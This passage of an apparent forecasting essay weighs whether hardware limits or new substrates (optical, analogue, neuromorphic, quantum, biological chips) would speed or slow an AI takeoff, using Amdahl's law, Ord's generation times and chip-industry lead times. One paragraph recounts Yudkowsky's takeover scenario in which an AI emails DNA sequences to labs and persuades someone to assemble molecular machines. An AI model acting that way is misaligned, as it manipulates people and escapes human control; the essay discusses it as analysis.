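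AI also doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to be cheap. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. An AI worker that used 5,000 times as much power would need $10 of electricity an hour, far less than many professionals earn. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to support a larger brain. But a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so we can infer little from the limit on pregnancy about what a data centre can support.

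### How the forecasts have done

Dettmers's weakest claim is that GPU performance per dollar peaked in 2018. According to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier, it grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Lower precision partly explains such gains, and Dettmers would call that a one-off, but chips have also improved without a change in number format. By Hennessy's figures, 16-bit speed per chip rose about 19-fold and memory bandwidth eightfold from the TPU v3 of 2018 to the TPU v7. The newer chip may well cost more and use more power, so this comparison doesn't measure value for money.

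Dettmers's account of memory has held up better. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation uses a new type of high-bandwidth memory that can carry about 63% more data per stack than the last, the kind of useful gain he expected. But Ma and Patterson report that prices for all kinds of memory surged in 2026 because of unexpected demand. Hennessy, who is much less pessimistic about chips overall, also thinks engineers have already made most of the easy gains from specialised AI chips.

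It is too early to judge the forecast that scaling will end, since two years from his essay is December 2027. Earlier forecasts of this kind give some reason to doubt it. In 2023, an article in Asterisk described several scenarios, including one in which slow memory was the main constraint. In that scenario, computing for the largest models could grow only threefold by 2030, and a model worthy of the name GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040, though the article also discussed ways around the problem. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The scenario assumed that memory bandwidth would keep to its old trend of 30-fold in 20 years, but by Ma and Patterson's figures, the memory attached to an Nvidia GPU has become about 13 times as fast in roughly ten years.

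Shortly before the essay, Dettmers also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau in AI progress. That was wrong. For example, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with little supervision rose steeply between March and August 2026. The progress of 2026 shows that whatever limits chips were approaching at the end of 2025 had not stopped AI from improving. It doesn't prove that AI can advance without better chips, because more computing power contributed to that progress.

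The claim about ability is weaker than the claim about chips, because it also requires software to have little room left to improve. Dettmers's own work provides a small counterexample. In 2024 he took a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model often misspelled function names, so he added a program that found the closest real name, and the score rose to 7%. Ensuring that its commands ended properly raised the score to 14%, and further changes of this sort brought it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. None of these changes required a better chip. Dettmers could fairly say that he was helping a weak model catch up, which he distinguishes from extending the frontier. But he also warns AI companies in his essay that research and better software could make their expensive data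 centres much less valuable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that software is nearly exhausted.

His definition of AGI also matters here. He expects robots to have a limited effect because data about the physical world is expensive to collect and factories already have specialised machines. Even if he is right about robots, AI could still automate AI research, which is almost entirely digital, and that would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. In January 2026, Dettmers urged people to learn to use AI agents or risk not finding a good job. He also said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his spoken notes.

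Even if he is right about chips and they stop improving altogether, other improvements could still make AI cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that these have been cutting the price of a given level of AI performance almost ninefold a year. At that rate, they would need only about seven months to make up for the cheaper computing that a three-year takeoff would lose. A takeoff lasting decades would lose far more, so the limits of silicon are a much better reason to expect a slow takeoff to be expensive than to doubt that a fast one will happen.

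## The view that a new kind of computer would make takeoff fast and cheap

With cost-effectiveness rising 49% a year, chips take about 17 years to improve a thousandfold. A new kind of computer might make the same gain in one step. Suppose a device did everything today's best chips do at a thousandth of the cost. At the earlier illustrative figure of $500 of hardware per AI worker, $1 million buys enough of today's chips to run 2,000 workers. The same money spent on the new device would run two million. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million, which a small company could afford.

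Cheap compute would also help if a shortage of chips for experiments limited a software-driven explosion. That limit is proportional to compute, so a thousand times as much compute would raise it a thousandfold, with any software improvements on top of that.

The people who make this case mostly work on hardware. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review of computing with light, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) say that the "supply of intelligence" depends mainly on how much compute is available. In Infobae's *Cómo la computación analógica puede reducir mil veces el gasto energético* (2026), the Cornell engineer Tianyi Chen says that analogue chips could cut energy use by up to a thousandfold, though this figure is a hope for the technology rather than a measurement.

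### Computers built atom by atom

An older version of the argument comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build things by placing individual molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler suggested that computers made this way could let AI think about a million times faster than people. *Nanosystems* (1992) gave detailed designs, including one for a mechanical computer that stores bits as the positions of sliding rods. Drexler calculated that such computers could perform 10^16 instructions a second per watt. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, one watt would be enough to run a hundred human-equivalent minds.

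The speed of manufacturing matters as much as the kind of computer. Drexler estimated that a molecular factory could assemble a one-kilogram product in under three hours. If that product could be another factory, and each factory built another every three hours, one factory would become 256 within a day. An AI with access to these factories could design new hardware and be running on it the same day, instead of waiting two years for a data centre.

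Yudkowsky used this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) to explain how a takeoff could be very fast even if the AI starts with only an internet connection. The AI would learn to design proteins that do particular jobs, email the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuade someone to mix what the laboratories send. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine, which would build a better one. Yudkowsky thought the first stage might take about a week.

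The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a molecular machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that the designs have no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules reliably. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be. Since then AI has become good at predicting how proteins fold and at designing new ones, which is part of Yudkowsky's first step, but nobody has built a molecular factory. That counts only a little against the scenario, which assumes an AI far better at design than any person. The main disagreement is over whether such an AI could get the chemistry right by calculation or would need years of experiments.

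Even if Yudkowsky is right, the cheap computers would arrive late in a takeoff, because an AI has to be well beyond human ability before it can invent them. They could make the end of the takeoff very fast, but they wouldn't make its beginning any cheaper. To make the beginning cheaper, somebody would have to build a new device before superhuman AI exists, and the only candidates are the ones researchers are working on now.

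### Amdahl's law

All of these candidates speed up only part of what an AI system does. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how much this limits the benefit. If a device makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job takes 100 minutes and a new device does 60% of it 100 times faster, those 60 minutes shrink to 0.6 and the other 40 don't change. The whole job then takes 40.6 minutes, which is about 2.5 times faster. If the device can do 90% of the job, the total falls to 10.9 minutes, which is about 9 times faster.

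| Share of the work the device can do | Device 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once a device is 100 times faster, speeding it up further achieves little unless it can also take over more of the work. By the same reasoning, Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) estimates that carbon nanotube transistors could at best double the energy efficiency of computing, because they leave the wires unchanged.

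The same arithmetic applies to cost, and it is a particular problem for new substrates because most of their advertised gains are in energy. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so a chip at the same price that used no electricity would make computing only 9% cheaper. Efficiency is worth more to a developer who can't get a bigger power supply, because the same supply could run more chips, though the developer would still have to buy them.

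### Optical chips

Optical chips look well suited to AI because they can multiply matrices in a single pass, and according to *LightCode* (2025), this operation takes up over 95% of the time and energy large transformers use. The chip encodes the input numbers in beams of light. Tunable components dim or mix the beams by amounts that represent the model's parameters, and detectors add up the light that comes out. Multiplying 64 numbers by a 64 × 64 matrix takes 4,096 multiplications, but the chip converts only 64 numbers into light and 64 back.

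Zhu and colleagues explain that these chips have an advantage because multiplications take almost no extra energy and because light of different colours can carry separate calculations through the same component. The advantage is commonly misunderstood as coming from faster signals, but signals in these chips travel at 30% to 50% of the speed of light in a vacuum, about as fast as in good electrical lines.

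Lightmatter, a start-up, has run the most impressive range of AI models on such a chip. Its processor, described in *Nature* in April 2025, combines about a million optical components with 50 billion transistors. It ran unmodified versions of ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model from 2018) and a program that plays Atari games. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts.

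In heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, Mario Chemnitz of the University of Jena, who was not involved in the work, calculates that Lightmatter's processor is ten times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 and comparable to the H100. But Lightmatter's own figures work out at about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, against 1.4 trillion for the H100, and an H100 does about 15 times as many operations a second. The number formats differ, so the comparison is rough. Lightmatter reports accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital chips, but heise online puts the processor at 90% of a conventional chip's accuracy on image classification and just under 30% on questions in ordinary language. Chemnitz adds that the company disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the technology conclusively.

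The main obstacle for optical computing is the energy needed to convert data and move it to and from memory. The power a converter needs doubles with every extra bit of precision, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16. *LightCode* reports that conversion and memory traffic often use ten times as much energy as the optical calculation. Suppose matrix multiplication accounts for 95% of a system's energy use, and optical hardware cuts that part a hundredfold. By Amdahl's law, total energy use falls by a factor of about 17. If conversion and memory traffic then add ten times the optical energy, matrix multiplication uses 11% of its original energy instead of 1%, and total energy use falls by a factor of only about 6.5.

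Some published efficiency figures count only part of the energy a system uses. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives 160 trillion operations per joule for Taichi, a Chinese optical chip, but that figure includes only the energy used on the chip. For PACE, a packaged processor from Lightelligence, it gives 4.2 trillion without the laser and 2.4 trillion with it. PACE's main demonstration was on optimisation problems, not on an AI model.

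Larger matrices need fewer conversions per multiplication. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs, which performs 27 multiplications with 12 conversions. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would allow a million multiplications with 2,000 conversions. The start-up Neurophos is trying to build one that size, using optical components that it says are 10,000 times smaller than usual. It projects about ten times the performance of Nvidia's Rubin chip at similar power (Jacobs, *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*). Converting signals would still use most of the power.

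These numbers are for a chip that nobody has tested and that Neurophos doesn't expect to ship before 2028. The company also intends it for prefill, the stage when a language model processes its input before generating output. If prefill took half the total time, a chip that did it ten times faster would make the whole process about 1.8 times faster.

Writing is harder to speed up, because memory bandwidth limits it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the limit for a single user as memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters and the memory bandwidth of an H100, this is

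3,350 GB per second ÷ 140 GB = 24 tokens per second

A perfect optical multiplier attached to the same memory would also produce 24.

Many optical designs also have trouble with attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Attention multiplies two matrices that both change as the text goes on. In the most common design, a mesh of interferometers, a processor must calculate new settings for every new matrix. Zhu and colleagues report that this can take 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix, enough time for a 5 GHz optical chip to perform 7.5 million steps. A different design, which uses fast modulators for both matrices, performed well in their simulation and was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. This is the best evidence for optical computing on modern models, though the simulated system was small and Zhu had helped to develop the design that performed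 best.

For now, light is more useful for moving data than for calculating. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, July 2026) reports that a Peking University system made AI inference over 100 times faster. The system uses light only to connect electronic chips, which still do all the arithmetic. According to Chip.pl's *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy. Chiny połączyły chipy światłem* (2026), the test used a five-layer network that removes noise from small pictures of clothes. Lightmatter has also turned to optical connections. It says that moving data would limit the overall gain even if computation used almost no energy.

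### Analogue chips that compute in memory

Analogue in-memory chips attack the data problem directly by doing the multiplication where the parameters are. Each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance, G. When the chip applies a voltage V to the cell, Ohm's law makes the current equal to G × V, and the currents from a whole line of cells add up on a shared wire:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

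The chip thus multiplies and adds without fetching any parameters.

The largest AI model with good published measurements on such hardware is a speech recognition model with 45 million parameters, which IBM researchers ran on five chips in 2023. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is about nine times the H100's figure for 16-bit arithmetic, but the analogue calculations are less precise, and the IBM chip left out digital circuits and memory that a real product would need. At nine million parameters per chip, a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 8,000 chips.

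Results for language models come mostly from simulation. Ordinary in-memory chips handle attention badly because their memory is slow to rewrite. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that instead stores the changing data as charge on tiny capacitors. In simulation, the circuit ran attention 100 times faster than an H100 and used 70,000 times less energy.

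Amdahl's law limits how much energy a more efficient attention mechanism can save overall. If attention accounted for a third of a model's energy use, making it either 100 or 70,000 times more efficient would make the whole model about 1.5 times as efficient. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that large overall savings require improving every component. In *CHIPSMORE*, Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a design that covers a complete model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. It was up to 2.4 times as fast as an H100 and up to 27 times as energy-efficient. The two designs differ, so Amdahl's law doesn't explain the whole gap between their results, but 27 is a much better guide than 70,000 to what such chips might save.

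Noise is the main obstacle. Cells hold only a limited number of distinct values, those values drift, and errors build up from one layer to the next. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) compensates for these errors by training a small set of extra parameters while leaving the main ones fixed. This improved results on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

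Companies are starting with smaller jobs. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) describes EnCharge's card for personal computers, which the company aims to run at 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts. That would be about 24 trillion operations per joule. The Chinese firm Anatrix makes an analogue chip that solves matrix equations in one step. According to company figures in Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip*, its method cut the computation needed to update parameters by 92% for one AI model and 56% for another, but updating parameters is only part of training.

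The claim that a new device would put powerful AI within reach of small budgets depends partly on whether the device can train models. Most analogue and optical prototypes run models already trained on ordinary chips. Training constantly rewrites a model's parameters, and some of the memories these prototypes use wear out when rewritten too often. A device good only for inference would let a small group run many copies of an existing model if the model's developer released it, but the group would still need a large budget to train a better one.

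### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. Each artificial neuron has its own memory beside it and computes only when a signal arrives, so the chip saves energy when most of its neurons are idle. One of the largest systems, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips.

However, size has not led to strong language models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the largest language models built from such neurons are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in common use. A transformer uses most of its parameters for every token, which wastes the chip's main advantage, and researchers have not learned how to train alternatives to transformers at scale.

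Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-parameter language model for Intel's chip. Based on a preliminary implementation, they estimate that it would generate about 41 tokens a second, nearly three times as many as similar-sized transformers on a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and use about half as much energy per token.

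### Thermodynamic and reversible computing

Ordinary chips spend energy suppressing random noise. Thermodynamic and probabilistic computers use the noise to draw random samples, which some AI models and optimisation methods need in large numbers. Their basic unit is often a p-bit, which flips between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability.

The hardware has been used for little AI work so far. In *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (2025), Melanson and colleagues connected eight noisy circuits and used them to draw samples and invert small matrices. The start-up Extropic has projected that its design could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy, but this is a calculation for hardware it had not yet built at the necessary size.

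The measured gains are smaller. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine that used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU to find low-energy arrangements of a million interacting magnets. This isn't an AI task, and the machine is made of programmable silicon chips. A better GPU program might also remove much of the advantage. The one used took 20 picoseconds per magnet flip, while specialised programs for a simpler version of the problem have needed only 3 to 5 on an old graphics card.

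For AI, the bigger obstacle is that sampling is usually a small part of the computation. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) compares how efficiently different devices produce 32-bit random numbers for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. But most of the computation in a conventional diffusion model is running a neural network between the random steps, so even free random numbers would hardly change its cost. To benefit, developers would need models that consist mostly of sampling.

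Reversible computers save energy in a different way. Besides getting round Landauer's limit, they recover most of the energy that an ordinary chip turns into heat when it charges and discharges its wires. To do so, the chip has to change its voltages slowly. Charging a wire of capacitance C through a resistance R over a time t wastes roughly

E = (RC/t) × CV²

so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy. Unfortunately, it also means buying ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. At the H100's 2023 price of $30,000, a developer would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing could make sense if chips became very cheap or power very scarce, but no reversible chip has run a large AI model.

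### Quantum computers

Quantum computers speed up particular kinds of calculation, and multiplying large matrices of ordinary numbers isn't obviously one of them. They could factor large numbers far faster than any known method on ordinary computers, because factoring has a structure they can exploit. Their advantage is smaller for a general search, where finding one item among N takes about √N checks instead of the roughly N an ordinary computer needs.

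A quantum search of a trillion possibilities takes about a million checks instead of a trillion. But an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so if each check takes a thousand operations, it can check all trillion in about one second. A quantum computer doing a million error-corrected operations a second, which is optimistic for early machines, would need about 17 minutes for its million checks. It would catch up with the H100 only on searches large enough to take both machines about 12 days. A thousand H100s would stay ahead of it on much longer searches.

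Loading data is another problem. A quantum computer can represent a huge list of numbers with few quantum bits, but putting an ordinary dataset into that form may take as many steps as the list has numbers. Some apparent advantages have also disappeared. In 2016 two researchers published a quantum method for recommending products, and it seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Two years later Ewin Tang found an ordinary method that removed the exponential gap.

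Tests of quantum machines on AI have used small tasks, such as sorting simple data into two classes, that an ordinary computer can do easily. Lightmatter, a company with a competing technology, lists error correction, scale and the shortage of useful algorithms as the main obstacles. A quantum computer could still help AI indirectly, for example by simulating materials for better chips. Running millions of AI workers on one would require an algorithm that nobody has found.

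### Living neurons

Some researchers grow neurons on a grid of electrodes that stimulate the cells and record their responses. Neurons appeal to them for their ability to learn as well as their low energy use. Neurons store memories and process signals in the same place, and they rewire themselves as they work. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025) reports that such cultures have improved at the video game Pong and behaved as simple logic gates, and adds its own experiment in which they distinguished Braille letters. The culture that played Pong had about 800,000 neurons, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

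No one has measured a gain over silicon on an AI task of any size. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) argues that operations per watt, the usual measure for comparing brains with chips, is a poor fit for living cells because they don't do that kind of arithmetic. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) argues that any claim about energy should include the equipment for keeping the cells alive, recording, stimulation and digital control, which could easily use more energy than the neurons in a small culture.

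*Beyond Silicon* (2026) adds that there are far fewer electrodes than neurons, so most of the culture's activity never reaches the computer, and that no two cultures are alike. The differences between cultures are probably the most serious problem for a takeoff. A developer can copy a trained digital AI worker a million times, but as far as anyone knows, a trained culture can't be copied, so each new worker would have to grow and learn separately.

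### Would new algorithms change the picture?

Supporters of new substrates reply that these tests are unfair. Researchers developed today's AI models on GPUs and kept the methods that GPUs happened to run well, which Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. A different device might suit different models, which nobody has developed because the device barely exists. Oguz, Yildirim and colleagues (2025) write in *Resource-efficient photonic networks for next-generation AI computing* that light offers fast and efficient computing provided that algorithms exploit its strengths.

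The reply is reasonable, and by Amdahl's law it could matter a great deal, because a new algorithm can raise the share of the work that a device can do, which helps much more than making the device faster. For example, *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft optical computer running models that repeat a calculation until the answer settles. The signals stay analogue throughout, so the machine avoids a digital conversion at every step. It could classify images, though only with very small models.

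Leroux and colleagues show that developers might not have to train a new model from scratch. They replaced parts of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with versions that suited their circuit. This made the model almost useless at first, but after they rescaled its signals and trained it further, it averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original. A larger version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for its original. Leroux and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to shorter training, since an ordinary model trained from scratch in the same way scored 50.2%.

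The language model from Abreu and colleagues is the most direct test, because it avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. Its parameters take only three values (1, 0 or −1), so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. It also keeps a running summary of the text, so it doesn't slow down as the text gets longer. Abreu and colleagues estimate that, when generating text for one user, the model would run three times as fast on Intel's chip as on an H100 and use at most one-fourteenth of the energy.

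That comparison favours Intel's chip, since an H100 that serves one user with such a small model is mostly idle. When the same model processed a long text, which used more of the H100's capacity, the H100 was about 13 times as fast as Intel's chip and used a quarter of the energy. The redesigned model also averaged 39.6% on language tests, while a transformer of the same size scored 41.1% and Qwen2, a slightly larger transformer with better training, scored 51.1%. The gap to the first transformer is small, and better training might close much of the gap to Qwen2, but nobody knows whether the design would work as well at a thousand times the size.

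New algorithms also help existing chips. By the calculation in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples the maximum speed at which any chip can generate text. Nvidia's memory bandwidth grew by about the same factor between the A100 and the B200. A new device has to beat a GPU running the best software available at the time, and that software keeps improving while engineers develop the device.

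If AI automates research, it could narrow this disadvantage by redesigning models for unfamiliar hardware, much of it in simulation before the hardware is ready. But a developer with AI that could do this would already have a large AI workforce on ordinary chips. People would therefore have to develop both the device and the algorithms before a new kind of computer could make the start of a takeoff cheap. So far, the redesigned models that have run on real hardware are tiny.

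## How long new hardware takes to arrive, and whether AI can shorten the wait

New hardware can speed up a takeoff only if it comes into use before the takeoff is over. Whether it does depends on how long it takes to turn an idea into a large number of working machines, and on how much of that time AI could save. The forecasters covered so far disagree about both. In Solomonoff's arithmetic, the wait can shrink almost to nothing, while those who expect a software-driven explosion think the first new hardware would arrive too late to matter much.

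### Why the length of each round matters

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat progress as continuous, as if an AI that became 0.1% better would immediately start improving itself 0.1% faster. Ord points out that real feedback comes in rounds, because somebody has to train a model or make a chip before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

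Rounds make a surprisingly large difference to the mathematics. Suppose an AI's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each improvement takes effect only at the end of a year, A increases by A² once a year and goes

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

After five years the AI is over three million times as capable, but its capability is still finite. Assuming larger gains from each round wouldn't change that, because only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

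Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold. The time per generation must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations take a finite total time, and the gains from those generations must add up to more than any fixed limit.

A tiny change in how fast the rounds shrink can matter more than an enormous difference in what each one achieves. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the rounds shrink towards zero and a million of them take only about 14 years, but the total time still grows without limit. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 100 years. Capability then reaches infinity within that time, even if the first round adds only 1,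 the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

Forecasters usually track doubling time, which depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. In the A² example, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round still takes a year. A falling doubling time is a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but it doesn't show that growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

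Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which better software enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. The size of the workforce during each delay depends on software finished before that delay began, so software can improve only by a finite amount in that time. They use Chan and colleagues' estimates of how research labour improves software. With no delay and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software quality reaches infinity after 19 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software a thousand times better than at the start would become a million times better about six months later, and a trillion times better about six months after that. Growth this fast would hit some other limit long before it mattered that software quality stayed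 finite.

How long a round takes depends on what the AI is improving, and Ord's examples range from seconds to decades. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, takes months. Designing a successor to the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

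Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly. A model that keeps rewriting its scaffold but never changes itself will probably find a few good ideas and then stall.

### When the rounds cannot get any shorter

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they stop falling, growth depends on how much each generation adds. Growth is linear if each adds a fixed amount, and exponential if each adds a fixed proportion. If the proportion keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, as in the A² example, but never reaches infinity.

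Ord finds a fixed proportion quite plausible and describes how an explosion might then unfold. Growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and flatten as the technology nears its limits.

A floor also changes Solomonoff's series, whose ever-shorter doublings reach infinity after four years. Suppose no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because factories can't bring a new chip into production any faster. The series becomes

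2 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + …

After four years, computers are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles every six months, and after ten years they are about 65,000 times as fast. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would be 32 times as fast. The floor prevents a singularity, but most people would still call the takeoff explosive.

Short rounds can also beat a large leap. If software improves by 30% every three months, twenty rounds fit into five years, and the total gain is

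1.3^20 ≈ 190

A single new chip technology that makes computing 100 times cheaper but takes five years to arrive gives a smaller and later gain than software progress. After three years, software has improved about 23-fold and the new chip has not yet arrived.

The comparison depends on software continuing to improve by 30% a round. At 20% a round, it would improve only 38-fold in five years, less than the chip would provide. The break-even rate is about 26%. Since ideas tend to get harder to find, a forecaster who prefers the software route needs a reason to think that the twentieth round will be nearly as productive as the first. At 30% a round, a developer with both software gains and the chip would gain about 19,000-fold, so the chip would still be very valuable if the takeoff lasted long enough to use it.

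### How long hardware takes today

Ord uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography as his example of a loop that takes decades. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 436 for some of the lamps in use in 1984.

*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) recounts the history from inside ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV lithography machines. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first images in the mid-1980s, and his audience at a 1986 meeting was highly sceptical. ASML started its own programme in 1997, shipped its first prototypes in 2006 and delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. The first product containing a chip made with EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019, 22 years after ASML's programme started and more than 30 after the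 first images. Jos Benschop, who led the early work at ASML, had forecast volume production for 2006. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

Much of the delay came from problems that engineers could solve only by building things. Nearly every material absorbs extreme-ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum. Lasers produce the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, which turns them into plasma. The team struggled for years to reach 250 watts, the power needed to print 125 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) an hour. Chipmakers then had to adapt their light-sensitive coatings, the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and their design software. Nine years passed between the first machine at Samsung and the phone.

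Other delays were due more to a lack of money and confidence. Early researchers had trouble finding funds, and in 2001 ASML gave the prototype to a small group with modest resources. A government or company convinced that a technology would decide an AI race would probably spend more and start sooner. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography was also unusually hard to develop, and most chip improvements take less time.

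TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, gives more typical figures. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that developing a new manufacturing process, building capacity for it and increasing production now takes five to seven years in all.

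His example was A14, a process TSMC plans to use in volume from 2028. Compared with its current 2-nanometre process, A14 should make chips 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or cut their power use by 25% to 30% at the same speed. That is useful, but far smaller than the hundredfold gain in the illustration.

Wei said repeatedly that there are "no shortcuts", partly in answer to questions about Elon Musk's plan to build a rival factory, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC's actions support his claim. In April it was already trying to hurry its builders and equipment suppliers, and he still expected supply to be very tight in 2027. By July it had raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. TSMC has so much unmet demand that it would presumably have shortened the wait already if money could easily do so.

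Factories also take time to switch to a new process. In the second quarter of 2026, the 2-nanometre process brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, while the older 3- and 5-nanometre processes brought in 63%.

A developer can get better hardware sooner by designing a new chip for a factory that already exists. Davidson and colleagues write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a factory can begin printing a finished design within weeks. Finishing the design takes much longer. TSMC says in a call posted on the industry forum SemiWiki that its customers now start working with it at least two to three years in advance.

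| Step | Time it takes now |
|---|---|
| Train a leading AI model | about 3 months |
| Work with the manufacturer before a new chip goes into production | at least 2 to 3 years |
| Build a chip factory | 2 to 3 years |
| Bring the factory to full output | another 1 to 2 years |
| Develop a new process and bring it to high volume | 5 to 7 years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, from ASML's first programme to the first product | 22 years |

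Once production starts, a new design spreads fairly quickly because the industry is growing fast. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If factories switched all their production to a new design no better than the old ones, they would need about seven months of output to match everything already installed. With a design that got ten times as much computing out of every factory, they would need only about a month of output, on top of the time it takes to make each chip. Nobody has such a design, but this is why a clever use of existing factories could affect a takeoff much sooner than a new kind of factory could.

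Chips can keep improving during a short takeoff despite long lead times. A new process takes five to seven years, but TSMC works on several generations at once, so customers wait less than that between one process and the next. Improvements that engineers began years ago will keep arriving whatever AI does. The feedback from AI to better chips is slow, though. If AI took over the development of new processes in 2027 and worked only at today's pace, the first chips to benefit would reach high volume between 2032 and 2034.

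### How the two hardware loops work

Davidson and colleagues describe a chip technology loop in which existing factories produce better chips, these chips can run more AI researchers, and the researchers improve the chips again. The main delays are fitting new technology into the factories, which takes months, and printing enough chips to matter, which takes many months.

The chip production loop adds the physical work, from mining the raw materials to running the factories. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots, so growth needn't depend on finding new ideas. Davidson and colleagues give this loop about an 80% chance of producing accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for the chip technology loop. But the chip production loop has the longest delays.

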